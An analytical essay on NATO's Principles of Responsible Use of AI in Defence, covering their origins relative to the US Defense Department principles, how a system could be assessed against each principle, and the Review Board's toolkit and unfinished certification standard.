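# NATO's Principles of Responsible Use for Artificial Intelligence: The Advisory Group, the 2021 Strategy and the Review Board

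## Where the Principles came from and how much the Advisory Group shaped them

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (the Principles) are six commitments about how the alliance and its members develop and use military AI. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO's defence ministers agreed to them on 21 October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy, which NATO (2021) announced with a public summary.

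NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of European and North American states, founded in 1949. It had thirty members in 2020, when Steven Hill, who had left his post as its legal adviser that February, surveyed its early work on AI in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*. Finland and Sweden have joined since. Collective defence is one of NATO's three core tasks. The alliance decides by consensus, so a common text on AI must be acceptable to every member.

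NATO's member states, called Allies, each control their own armed forces and the AI those forces use. The NATO Enterprise is much smaller and consists of the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. In the Brookings Institution's panel discussion *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), Michael Street, who led data science at NATO's digital agency, said that NATO has no attack capabilities itself but coordinates those of its members. Allies and NATO both signed up to the Principles, but the AI that most worries people, the kind that helps to select or strike targets, would mostly belong to Allies.

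NATO classes AI as an emerging and disruptive technology (EDT), its term for a technology it expects to change defence. In December 2019, NATO's leaders picked seven EDTs: AI, data and computing, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology, hypersonic technology and space. NATO (2021) promised a separate strategy for each, and AI's came first.

### The Advisory Group and its two reports

In July 2020 NATO's Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, appointed twelve experts from universities and industry to advise on emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). Deeph Chana of Imperial College London chaired this Advisory Group. The group advised the Innovation Board, where NATO's senior leaders meet under the Deputy Secretary General to coordinate work on new technology.

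The group's *Annual Report 2020* came out in March 2021. Only one sentence, in the chapter on financing, recommends that NATO publish principles of responsible use. The group's reason was that civilian innovators are wary of defence money and NATO needed to win their trust. Most of the report is about technical skills, networks of innovation centres, a research agency and an investment bank.

Readers at the time do not seem to have treated the report's request for principles as one of its main points. NATO's own announcement of the report covered the advice on financing, innovation centres, business models and technical literacy, but left the request out. An article from the chair's own university, Swinscow-Hall's *NATO should be a global driver of a values-based innovation agenda*, discussed values at length without mentioning it either. On values, the group wanted new technologies to sustain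 peace and prosperity "in full alignment with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights" and with the United Nations' development goals, which is much more ambitious than a code for military AI but also much less specific.

The second report, for 2021, never mentions the Principles, although ministers had adopted them before the group delivered it in April 2022. The foreword, published under Chana's name (NATO, 2021), mentions the endorsement of the AI strategy in half a sentence, as one of several signs of the alliance's ambition. The group came closest to the subject when it remarked that NATO needs diverse staff to deal with questions such as the responsible and ethical use of technology.

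Elsewhere in that report, the group took credit for its work on three other projects. It wrote that it had advocated the network that became the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency that supports start-ups, and that it had done "significant work" on DIANA's charter. It also described helping officials to structure the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund, and advising on a new policy for recruiting and keeping technical talent. These three projects were the report's declared subject, so one shouldn't read too much into the absence of the Principles. Still, when the foreword lists the areas identified in the first report where NATO had since moved fast, it includes financing, innovation ecosystems and talent, but not ethics.

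A second Advisory Group, again of twelve members, took over in autumn 2022 and first met on 24 October. NATO appointed it for two years, so its term ended in autumn 2024, and there is no sign of a third group. NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists among the current bodies the Innovation Board and the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (the Review Board), which NATO set up in October 2022 to help put the Principles into practice. The page does not list an Advisory Group. This is weak evidence on its own, because the page's timeline also omits the second group, but together with the expired term it makes it likely that no group is active today.

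### The order of events

The claim that the Advisory Group shaped the Principles rests largely on the group having recommended them seven months before they appeared. The timeline looks different when it also includes events in Washington and within NATO's staff.

- **December 2019.** NATO's leaders agree a roadmap for the seven EDTs.
- **January 2020.** Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, head of the Pentagon's AI centre, discusses AI partnerships with NATO and European Union counterparts in Brussels.
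- **February 2020.** The US Defense Department adopts five ethical principles for AI.
- **July 2020.** Stoltenberg appoints the Advisory Group.
- **28 September 2020.** The group presents its first recommendations to the Innovation Board.
- **24 November 2020.** The deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit, the staff team for technology policy, publishes an article on AI policy that includes principles of responsible use.
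- **February 2021.** Defence ministers endorse a general strategy on EDTs.
- **March 2021.** The group's first report comes out.
- **July 2021.** NATO says that it is finalising the AI strategy and that principles of responsible use will be at its core.
- **21 October 2021.** Defence ministers agree the AI strategy.

The idea of the principles predates March 2021. NATO said that "robust principles of responsible use" already underpinned the EDT strategy that ministers endorsed in February 2021. The Advisory Group could still have influenced the idea, because it had been talking to NATO for months by then. The best case for its influence starts with the September 2020 meeting. NATO (2020) reported that the group "underlined the importance of developing strong ethical principles" there, and that the International Staff (NATO's civilian headquarters staff) would take its recommendations forward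 in close consultation with the experts.

But others had the idea before September too. Hill, writing in 2020 when NATO had no agreed policy on AI, suggested that work under the EDT roadmap could identify commonly accepted legal and ethical principles, such as respect for international law, keeping humans in the loop and clear accountability. He could already point to the five American principles and to France's defence AI strategy, which rested on international law, sufficient human control and the responsibility of human command.

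The Americans wanted other countries to write AI principles too. *US Department of Defense Adopts Five Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Maéva EB, 2020) quoted Shanahan offering the US approach as "a framework for likeminded nations to follow" in doing so. He also said his talks in Brussels had shown much common ground. This was about five months before the Advisory Group existed.

### Side by side with the American principles

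NATO wrote in the public summary of the strategy that the Principles "were developed based on Allied approaches and relevant work in applicable international fora". Some Allies already had principles of their own. The summary does not mention the Advisory Group, but an official text may leave out an adviser. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the wording of the Principles with the five principles that the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* made public in February 2020.

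| NATO, October 2021 | United States, February 2020 | Wording in common | Main differences in NATO's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No separate principle; the announcement names the law of war and treaties as the existing framework | None | A principle of its own, with humanitarian and human rights law |
| Responsibility and Accountability | Responsible | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "Clear human responsibility" in place of the duty on Defense Department personnel |
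| Explainability and Traceability | Traceable | Methodologies, sources and procedures as the means to transparency | No "auditable", no "documentation"; adds checks at NATO or national level |
| Reliability | Reliable | "of such capabilities will be subject to testing and assurance within those" | "Robustness" for "effectiveness"; adds certification procedures |
| Governability | Governable | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Adds "appropriate human-machine interaction"; switching off becomes one example of a possible step |
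| Bias Mitigation | Equitable | Steps to minimise "unintended bias" | "Proactive" for "deliberate"; adds data sets |

The two texts share a run of twelve words on testing, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although any two texts on military AI would share some topics and perhaps some headings. A small slip in NATO's reliability principle also suggests that NATO adapted the American text. The principle begins with "AI applications", NATO's usual term in the six principles, but then refers to the safety of "such capabilities" without having mentioned any capabilities. The phrase makes sense in the American text, where the sentence starts with "AI capabilities". Someone at NATO seems to have changed the first noun and forgotten to change the second.

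Governability is the principle whose history is easiest to trace through its wording. The American principle calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. In a November 2020 article in NATO's magazine, *NATO Review* (NATO, 2020), the deputy head of the Innovation Unit used almost the same terms to describe a principle of governability, his example of what "certain national principles" demand of engineers. He listed lawfulness, responsibility, reliability and governability as concepts on which Allied governments had already made public commitments. These match four of NATO's six eventual headings, in whole or in part. He wrote that national principles, together with eleven guiding principles from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, would offer "a baseline for further consultations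 among Allies".

The author was very likely Edward Hunter Christie. According to his Aspen Institute biography, Christie left NATO in 2020 as deputy head of that unit, was lead author of NATO's white paper on AI the same year, and was lead consultant on the AI strategy in 2021. He was therefore central to the drafting from start to finish, and if the article is his, it shows that he had the American text in view. In *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Christie wrote that the Principles "build on emerging national commitments", and as his source for their endorsement he cited a 2021 article on the strategy that he had written with Zoe Stanley-Lockman. He did not mention the Advisory Group, but he noted that in 2020 he had been the Innovation Unit's liaison with the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise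 on US policy.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, said at a public event in June 2023 that NATO's principles were very similar to the Pentagon's and that this was "not an accident", according to Clark's *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*. He attributed the similarity to common values, which would explain why the two lists cover similar subjects but hardly why they share phrases. Horowitz was also arguing for American leadership and had good reason to stress the likeness, but the texts are as similar as he said.

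The need for agreement among thirty governments helps to explain why the drafters worked this way. By Christie's calculation, the United States alone accounted for about 70 per cent of the alliance's defence spending. Using language that Washington had already adopted, after fifteen months of domestic consultation, more or less secured its consent in advance. The additions look like what other Allies would want. The principle on lawfulness matches the first of the French principles, and "appropriate human-machine interaction" at least resembles the French insistence on human control. All six principles can be explained without the Advisory Group's report. The group's distinctive language, about the UN's development goals and the longer-term aim of removing the motives for conflict, does not appear in them, unless one counts the reference to human rights law.

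### What the group may still have influenced

It would be unfair to judge the group only on the text of the Principles, since it never offered one. It asked NATO to *publish* principles, and NATO published them word for word, though it released only a summary of the rest of the strategy. The group's advice could also reach officials easily, because its secretariat was the Innovation Unit, where Christie worked on AI policy. But officials who already planned to propose principles could equally have mentioned the idea to the experts, since an outside recommendation would have helped them persuade thirty governments. No public evidence shows that this happened, but the sequence of dates would be the same if it had.

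When NATO introduced the second group in 2022, it wrote that the first had given "invaluable inputs that helped shape NATO's innovation initiatives". This praise is vague, but it can be read as covering the Principles, because two sentences earlier NATO had named the AI strategy, DIANA and the Innovation Fund as examples of its initiatives. It is also the sort of thing organisations write when they thank departing advisers. The group's second report gives details of its contribution to DIANA and the fund, but nobody has given any for the AI strategy. When Street was asked at the Brookings event how the strategy had come about, he said his agency's engineers had worked closely with the policy staff at headquarters to keep the document tied to what was technically achievable, and he did not mention the outside experts.

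I think the reasons given for the Principles are better evidence of their origin than the tribute is. The group wanted principles to reassure civilian innovators, whereas NATO's public summary explained them as a way to give Allies and NATO a coherent approach, so that their forces can work together. If NATO had taken the idea from the group, one would expect the summary to include some of the group's argument. That argument appears a year later in NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022), which lists building trust with "publics, innovators" and others as the first aim. By then the idea was common enough that this proves little about who had it first.

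The content of the Principles came from national texts, above all the American one, and the evidence for this is about as strong as it can be without the drafting files. Whether the Advisory Group made NATO quicker or more willing to publish them is an open question, though a modest effect is quite plausible. But recommending ethical principles for AI was fairly standard advice by 2020, and an expert panel that gave it was likely to see it followed.

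A few documents would help show whether the Advisory Group influenced the Principles or only recommended what NATO already planned to do. The most useful is the 2020 white paper on AI. If Christie and his colleagues proposed public principles there before 28 September, the idea cannot have originated with the group's presentation. The slides from that presentation would show whether the group meant AI in particular or new technology in general, which NATO's short notice of the meeting leaves unclear. Minutes of the Innovation Board could show whether officials cited the group when they argued for principles. Drafts of the strategy matter most for the question of publication. If one draft kept the Principles internal and a later one released them with a note crediting the experts, that would be evidence that the Advisory Group had influenced the decision to publish.

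## How to check an AI system against the six Principles

The 2021 strategy has four aims. NATO wants to set an example by using military AI responsibly, and to bring AI into Allied forces faster and in a form that lets their systems work together. It also wants to protect its own AI and its ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use of AI by others.

The Principles are a political commitment. Allies and NATO "commit to ensuring" that the AI they develop or consider for deployment will follow them, but no treaty makes this commitment binding. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) treats them, like the American and British principles, as guidance without legal force. NATO calls them a baseline for Allies and says they do not change existing national and international obligations. An Ally that ignores a Principle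 therefore breaks its commitment to its partners, but acts illegally only if some other rule forbids the same conduct.

The full strategy may define words that the summary leaves vague, but it is not public, so an outside assessor can't use those definitions.

NATO (2021) announced that the strategy "sets standards of responsible use". An engineering standard includes a way to check whether a product meets it. Street and his NATO colleague Sandro Bjelogrlic wrote in the 2024 book *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that responsible military AI needs a clear vision, a framework to guide developers, and tests that allow independent validation. The Principles supply the vision and cover every type of AI, from translation software to target recognition. But the summary doesn't list the evidence that would prove compliance, so an assessor has to work that out from the wording of the Principles.

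### Lawfulness

AI applications must comply with national and international law. NATO names humanitarian law and human rights law in particular, with the qualification "as applicable".

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. Three of its rules matter most for AI that helps with attacks. Distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including when they choose weapons. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out these precautions. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol, so "as applicable" means slightly different things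 for different Allies.

These rules govern what people do with a system, so nobody can certify the system as lawful in general. The same detector might be lawful to use against tanks in an empty desert but not in a city. An assessor would ask for a legal review that specifies the targets, surroundings and manner of use it covers, and would compare that review with the operators' instructions. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes how the developers of Athena AI, a targeting aid from Australia, which is not an Ally, worked with legal specialists on a framework. The framework was meant to get Athena AI through an Article 36 review, the check on new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires of states.

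The Lawfulness Principle adds no legal duty, since Allies already had to obey the law. Liivoja sees some use in stating it separately, because it shows that responsible use requires more than obeying the law. The Principle doesn't specify whose interpretation applies when Allies disagree about the law.

### Responsibility and Accountability

People must develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". As Liivoja points out, such wording mixes two questions: how much people take part while a system is running, and who answers for the result.

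An assessor would need evidence from practice to answer the first question. An organisation chart is weak evidence if the operator has four seconds to consider each alert. Training records also help. Athena AI's operators, for example, were to learn when to cross-check its output and how to read the confidence ratings it attaches to people and objects. For the second question, the assessor would want the name and authority of whoever approved the training data, released the system and ordered its use.

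NATO does not specify how much judgement is enough, or whose judgement is required. Responsibility is even harder to assign when several Allies fight together. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) lists three parties that might be responsible for a disputed strike: the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensors supplied the data, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold for engagement. Nobody has settled in advance which of them would be responsible.

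### Explainability and Traceability

AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", in part through reviews of its methods and sources and through validation by NATO or an Ally. Records are easier to check than operators' understanding. They would include the origin of the training data, each version of the model, the approval of each change, and logs that would let an investigator reconstruct a particular output. To check understanding, an assessor could show operators new cases and ask them to predict where the tool will fail.

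NATO does not specify who must understand an AI system, though an engineer, a pilot and an accident investigator need different explanations of it. For weapons, Liivoja's reading of humanitarian law suggests that soldiers must at least know what a system can and cannot do, even if they don't know the physics of a projectile. Without that knowledge, they can hardly take care to spare civilians.

Simona Soare, a senior lecturer at Lancaster University, told Defence and Security Systems International that there is "no formula" for putting explainability into practice. Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, show why one would be hard to write. An underwater vehicle that hunts mines works from noisy data and often has to decide immediately, so its operator needs confidence levels in real time. A satellite operator usually has hours or days to avoid a collision, which leaves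 time for a detailed audit. Meerveld and Lindelauf combine five military domains, five types of operation and three levels of conflict into 75 contexts, and argue that the requirements of the Principles differ among them. A single rule on explanations would not suit both the mine-hunting vehicle's operator and the satellite operator, though 75 sets of rules would be unwieldy.

### Reliability

This is the most concrete of the six Principles. Every AI application needs "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its safety, security and robustness must be tested within those uses for as long as it is in service. An assessor can start by asking for the written use case, and can fail a system that has none. The assessor would then ask for test results for each condition the use case covers, repeat tests after every update, and a plan for detecting declines in performance.

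Liivoja notes that humanitarian law does not expressly require weapons to be reliable, although it is difficult to take proper precautions with unreliable ones. Human rights law also protects a force's own members. Courts have indicated that supplying poor equipment may breach a soldier's right to life if it contributes to the soldier's death.

NATO sets no pass mark, and a developer can make a weak system look reliable by defining a narrow use case, such as clear weather in daylight. The Principle also doesn't mention predictability, which the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed as a test of whether an autonomous weapon is acceptable. A tool can be right 95 per cent of the time and still make errors that follow no pattern its operator could learn.

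### Governability

People must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to act when a system shows unintended behaviour. NATO gives disengagement and deactivation as examples, but the summary defines neither. In ordinary usage, disengagement means the system stops its current task, as when a drone abandons its approach to a target but keeps flying, while deactivation means switching the system off. The difference matters because shutting down an aircraft in the air may be more dangerous than leaving it running with the fault.

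The summary does not specify who decides to stop a system, how fast it must respond, or how to test this. Useful evidence would come from trials that record how long operators take to notice a fault they were not warned about, and how long they then take to stop the system. Some trials should be run with the radio link jammed.

Noticing a fault may well be harder than switching the system off, and an off switch doesn't help while the wrong output still looks plausible. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions among a system's parts and which nobody programmed. They write that in battle-management software it could corrupt the system's pursuit of its goals and lead to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

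Governability also covers more than humanitarian law does. Liivoja gives the example of an AI system that tends to cause friendly fire, which breaks no rule of humanitarian law but would plainly be a problem under this Principle. The law does apply where civilians are at risk. Those in charge must cancel or suspend an attack once they see that it would be unlawful, which they can't do if nobody can call off the weapon.

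### Bias Mitigation

Allies and NATO must take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and in data sets. An assessor would look at what the data contain, compare error rates between groups or conditions, and ask what the developers did about any gap and when.

Read literally, the Bias Mitigation Principle is a duty to take steps, so a developer who tries and fails still complies. It also covers only *unintended* bias. If designers deliberately made a system treat men of fighting age as more likely to be combatants, this Principle would not apply, though the Lawfulness Principle might. The British principle is broader because it also covers harm.

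### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a military command tests a tool that flags vehicles in aerial photographs. The test uses 10,000 images, of which 100 contain one vehicle each. These figures are invented.

| Image | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in desert | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Vehicle in snow | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No vehicle | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All images | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

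The developers could truthfully report that the tool classifies 98 per cent of images correctly. This figure is close to worthless, because 9,900 of the 10,000 images are empty, so a tool that never raised an alert would be right 99 per cent of the time. The tool raises 90 correct alerts and 198 false alarms (2 per cent of the empty images), so only about 31 per cent of its alerts are right. Its detection rate falls from 97.5 per cent in desert to 60 per cent in snow.

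The drop in snow matters first for **reliability**. The tool may pass if the use case is desert surveillance, but it has a serious weakness if the use case is surveillance in any terrain. The size of that weakness is uncertain because, with only twenty snow images, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 39 and 78 per cent. An assessor should ask for more snow images and for false alarms broken down by terrain. The use case should also state how common vehicles are. If only one image in a thousand contained a vehicle, about 4 per cent of alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

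The 198 false alarms raise a question of **responsibility**, because someone has to check 288 alerts, more than two thirds of them wrong, and may stop looking carefully. Whether they also raise a question of **lawfulness** depends on how the alerts are used. A false alarm takes up a little time if an analyst checks it. But if a unit treats alerts as targets, most of those targets do not exist, and even a correct alert shows only that a vehicle is present, and that vehicle could be an ambulance.

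For **explainability**, the assessor would check whether operators know the figure for snow or have only seen the 98 per cent. For **governability**, the assessor would check whether anyone in the field would notice the decline and could suspend the tool when it snows. **Bias mitigation** also applies if the developers trained the tool mostly on desert images, because the Principle covers unintended bias in data sets, not only bias against people.

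The summary sets no threshold for any of these figures. R. S. Panwar, in the same 2024 book as Street and Bjelogrlic, argued that where a weapon system uses AI only to recognise objects or to aim precisely, rigorous testing "against specified performance standards" should be enough to control the risk. He wanted much stricter measures where AI takes part in the decision to attack. On his argument, an assessor of the vehicle detector needs a specified standard, which would probably have to come from the project's own requirements, so the people under assessment may have set it themselves.

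### Duties outside the six Principles

NATO also promised to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. That sentence names only NATO, while the sentences around it also name Allies. It does not require an Ally to assess its own targeting tool, although national rules may.

The wording on security is softer. Allies and NATO "should" develop certification requirements, with analysis of likely threats and tailored audits to stress-test their systems. For the vehicle detector, a stress test would mean hiring a team to try to fool it, for example by using camouflage or slipping doctored images into the training data. A detector that did well on ordinary photographs could do badly on this test, so evaluators need to report the two sets of results separately.

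The summary's commitment on bias covers both Allies and NATO and is aimed at traits such as gender and ethnicity. These traits matter little for a tool that finds vehicles but a great deal for one that picks out suspects at a checkpoint. To check the second tool for bias, an assessor would need error rates for women and men and for different ethnic groups, which requires test data labelled with those traits. Armed forces may not have such data, and privacy law may restrict its collection.

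### The dispute over vague wording and human control

Critics object that a word like "appropriate" permits almost anything. In *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Kaushik (2021) wrote that terms such as "appropriate levels" and "appropriately understandable" needed explaining. He also complained that the summary never mentions lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. He asked how NATO would judge Turkey's use of drones in Libya, which he regarded as such weapons. Soare objects that the Principles are voluntary and that no mechanism exists to make states keep them.

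Oktenli criticises the six Principles for being "principles, not thresholds". He imagines a coalition in which one Ally requires a person to authorise every engagement, while another lets weapons attack on their own inside an approved area. Both could call their practice appropriate, and their systems might act together within a second on a shared network.

NATO's Principles refer to "judgment and care", "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction", but they do not explicitly require human control over the use of force. An Ally could argue that an officer who approved a weapon's settings hours before it was used had provided all three. The Allies' differing positions help to explain the omission. According to Oktenli, Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control. US policy permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate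 levels of human judgment", a standard that US guidance describes as deliberately flexible, and the United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control".

NATO officials say a flexible text was worth having. Nikos Loutas, the alliance's head of data and AI policy, told Defence and Security Systems International that reaching agreement took a long time, but it was "critical" for Allies to agree on what they meant by responsible use. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, David van Weel, then the senior NATO official for emerging security challenges, called the alliance "a trusted user" of AI whose members all subscribe to democratic values. That description does not help anyone assess a particular system, though it may reassure the public.

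A better argument against a strict common definition of human control is that it would have broken with the alliance's legal tradition. Hill described NATO's practice of "legal interoperability", under which the alliance does not demand a single body of law and expects each state to act lawfully under the rules that bind it. But Hill had also warned, before the strategy existed, that Allies might use the same words without agreeing on what they meant for a specific military use.

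Liivoja partly agrees with each side. He doubts that phrases such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" clarify much, but suspects that nobody could write a more detailed rule that held for all AI systems. This is because the human involvement that the law requires depends on the system and its surroundings. States must still keep enough control to meet their legal obligations. That guards against the worst readings of "appropriate", since an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful whatever the Principles permit. It does not settle how much a person must do, because humanitarian law does not directly address that.

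A tool with no defined use, no testing or nobody answerable for it fails on every reading of the text, so the critics overstate their case if they mean that any system would pass. They are right about the degree of human control, and Oktenli's own proposal casts doubt on the claim that Allies could not have agreed on anything firmer. Each state would declare its threshold in machine-readable form, and a shared system would apply the strictest one and log which it had used. Allies would need to agree on a procedure but could keep their different laws. The most cautious member would then set the limit for everyone on the network, and the others might well refuse to accept it.

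### What the autonomy plan of October 2022 adds

A year after the strategy, NATO approved a separate plan for autonomous systems. Defense One's *NATO Readies Strategy To Steer Use Of Autonomy* (2022), published before Allies negotiated the plan, reported that it would include moral and ethical guidelines. The public summary applies the existing six Principles to autonomous systems that use AI and lists no new ones. It also commits NATO to align with the eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that states endorsed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

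This partly answers Kaushik, because lethal autonomous weapons now appear in NATO policy by name. The guiding principles also rule out transferring accountability to machines, and call for weapons to operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". They are not specific to AI, so they can cover an autonomous weapon that runs on simple fixed rules, which the six Principles would not cover. But they too lack legal force, and a chain of command can be responsible without a person approving each attack.

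The plan also set goals for the Allies, including a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are and the ability to manage different levels of autonomy when their systems operate together. In August 2026 Oktenli judged that NATO had largely got the machines to work together, but that Allies still had not agreed whose limit applies when their rules conflict.

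## How the Review Board's assessments and certification are meant to work

NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up the Review Board on 13 October 2022. NATO's short founding summary gave it three aims: to build trust with the public, innovators and the people who will use the systems; to guide adoption by turning the Principles into standards and good practice; and to provide a forum where Allies and NATO staff can share information. The trust NATO seeks includes that of private firms. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) links NATO's talk of responsible use to its past difficulty in gaining credibility with them. The Advisory Group had made a similar argument.

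Each Ally nominates one member, so a full board now has 32 national nominees. They may come from government, universities, companies or civil society, and from fields ranging from computer science and engineering to law and philosophy. When the board first met, in February 2023, NATO (2023) reported that its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, alongside NATO's own specialists. With one seat per state, the board resembles a NATO committee more than an inspectorate, and it has the powers of a committee.

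### Who does what

The founding summary divides the work into four steps.

1. The board writes toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI. It draws on NATO's own projects and on good practice in companies, universities and civil society.
2. The people who run AI projects in the NATO Enterprise periodically assess those projects against the Principles.
3. Once the board has issued the standard, NATO Enterprise bodies ensure that projects comply with it.
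4. Allies may use any of this in their own forces, or none of it.

If a NATO command were building software to sort satellite pictures, the project lead would fill in a self-assessment and repeat it from time to time. The summary doesn't specify how often, who reads the answers or what happens if an answer is bad. The third step requires nothing until there is a standard, so until then self-assessment is the only check in the procedure.

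Allies take up the board's work "on a voluntary basis", according to its founding summary. People outside NATO sometimes credit the board with more power than this. For example, a question in a 2026 document from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, describes the board as setting binding standards for member states. NATO's own Nikos Loutas was more accurate in Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use* (2024), where he described a board that gives guidance, sets limits and helps Allies exchange information. However, "sets limits" still overstates the board's power, unless he meant limits on NATO's own staff.

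### What a certificate would prove

NATO decided from the start that the certification standard would be a process standard, which covers how people develop and check a system but sets no level of performance that the system must reach. This was sensible because NATO was trying out AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis, and no single error rate could suit all three. A process standard also copes better with updates, because it can require developers to test a model again after retraining, when the earlier results are out of date.

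If a project meets a good process standard, an outsider learns that somebody defined the use case, recorded where the data came from, ran the tests and took responsibility for the release, but not whether the system works well. The invented vehicle detector could pass despite its poor results in snow, as long as the team had measured them and recorded who accepted them. A much better detector could fail because nobody kept the test logs.

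The standard could narrow this gap by requiring each team to set a pass mark before testing and to hold back any system that falls short. A certificate would then show that the system had met a target, though the team would have chosen that target itself.

In 2023, NATO announced that the certification standard would help industry and institutions make sure that new projects comply with international law. Good development records can support a claim of compliance but can't establish it, because lawfulness depends on how a system is used. NATO also wanted the standard to provide "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability. Of these, traceability best suits a process standard because it consists largely of keeping records.

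### Whether NATO ever issued the standard

The certification standard was the board's first task, and in February 2023 NATO expected to have it by the end of that year. No public evidence shows that the board finished it.

In May 2024, five months after the deadline, Mimi Nguyen, an adviser on data and AI at NATO headquarters, gave an overview of the field, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024). Her list of the alliance's milestones in new technology since 2021 did not include the standard. She described the board's aims in almost the same words as the founding summary. Her slides also mention requests for assessments of AI applications among NATO's activities, so some assessments may already have been under way.

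Two months later, in the revised AI strategy, NATO listed "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" among the outcomes it wanted, and said it had yet to develop baseline recommendations on testing and certifying AI. In August 2025, twenty months after the deadline, NATO published a framework on data quality meant to support "the ongoing work for responsible AI toolkits and standards".

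That framework is the closest thing to a public result from 2025. It defines seven measurable qualities of data, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness, and calls for organisations to record where data came from and how it has changed since. Checking traceability would require these records, but NATO does not attribute the framework to the Review Board.

On its innovation page, updated on 30 November 2026, NATO still calls the board the focal point of its efforts to govern AI responsibly. The page's timeline lists the board's creation and first meeting but no later board activity. A finished standard would probably appear there, since the timeline includes smaller events such as the launch of a pilot product catalogue in July 2026, but it has gaps elsewhere. Searches of the web, news and research preprints in late 2026 found no announcement of the standard under any name and no publication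 by the board from 2025 or 2026. The searches did not cover NATO's standardization catalogue, where the standard could be listed under a different title.

Most likely no final version of the standard exists. NATO may have issued one internally, but that would be odd for a document intended to help "industries and institutions across the Alliance", because companies would need to read the standard to follow it.

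### The toolkit made with the Pentagon

The toolkits seem to have got further. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, told a conference in autumn 2024 that his office had "co-developed a version of the toolkit with NATO". According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, the developers mapped the American toolkit to NATO's Principles, and the NATO version is not public. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, had already listed a version for NATO as developed that February. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a set of webinar slides from August, also mentions it. All these accounts come from the American side. They do not name the Review Board as the Pentagon's partner, though writing toolkits is the Board's job, and they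 do not show whether anyone at NATO uses the toolkit.

The original American toolkit is public and is the best available guide to NATO's version. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs AI policy at the Pentagon, announced it in November 2023 (*Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023). The toolkit is an interactive questionnaire linked to a database of more than 70 technical tools and guides.

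The central assessment is called SHIELD, after the initials of its six steps, and the US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* explains it in detail. A team first works out which laws and principles apply and what could go wrong, and writes each risk down as a "statement of concern". It then decides how to measure each concern, tries to reduce the risk, and tests whether that worked. Finally, it checks that its documentation is complete and monitors the system in use for signs of decline. For an object detector, the toolkit suggests addressing part of governability with software that estimates how far to trust the detector in a given case, for example by recognising images unlike those in its training data.

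The questions are mostly about whether the team has a method. One set in the US Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* covers whether every requirement and concern has a suitable form of assessment, with benchmarks of success and failure. The toolkit specifies which roles do the work on each item and which give final approval. It also marks some items as "gates", which a team should settle before it moves to the next stage of development. But the team may have to define the threshold for passing a gate, and Johnson and Hanna describe the gates only as recommended.

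The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. But the guide says that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires projects to show that they have plans for following the department's AI principles, and that teams can use the toolkit to do this. NATO's founding summary mentions no comparable review for which a team could use a self-assessment.

The Pentagon apparently still maintains the toolkit, though it has changed the name. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) describes plans, as of that September, for more automation, versions for particular uses, and a portal where teams could share documents for reuse. The US Department of Defense calls it the "Reliable" AI toolkit on one undated page, while CDAO calls it the AI Assurance Toolkit on another and promises continuous updates. The second name is probably the current one, because CDAO's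 *AI Assurance* page also uses it, although the page has only "Coming Soon" under the heading.

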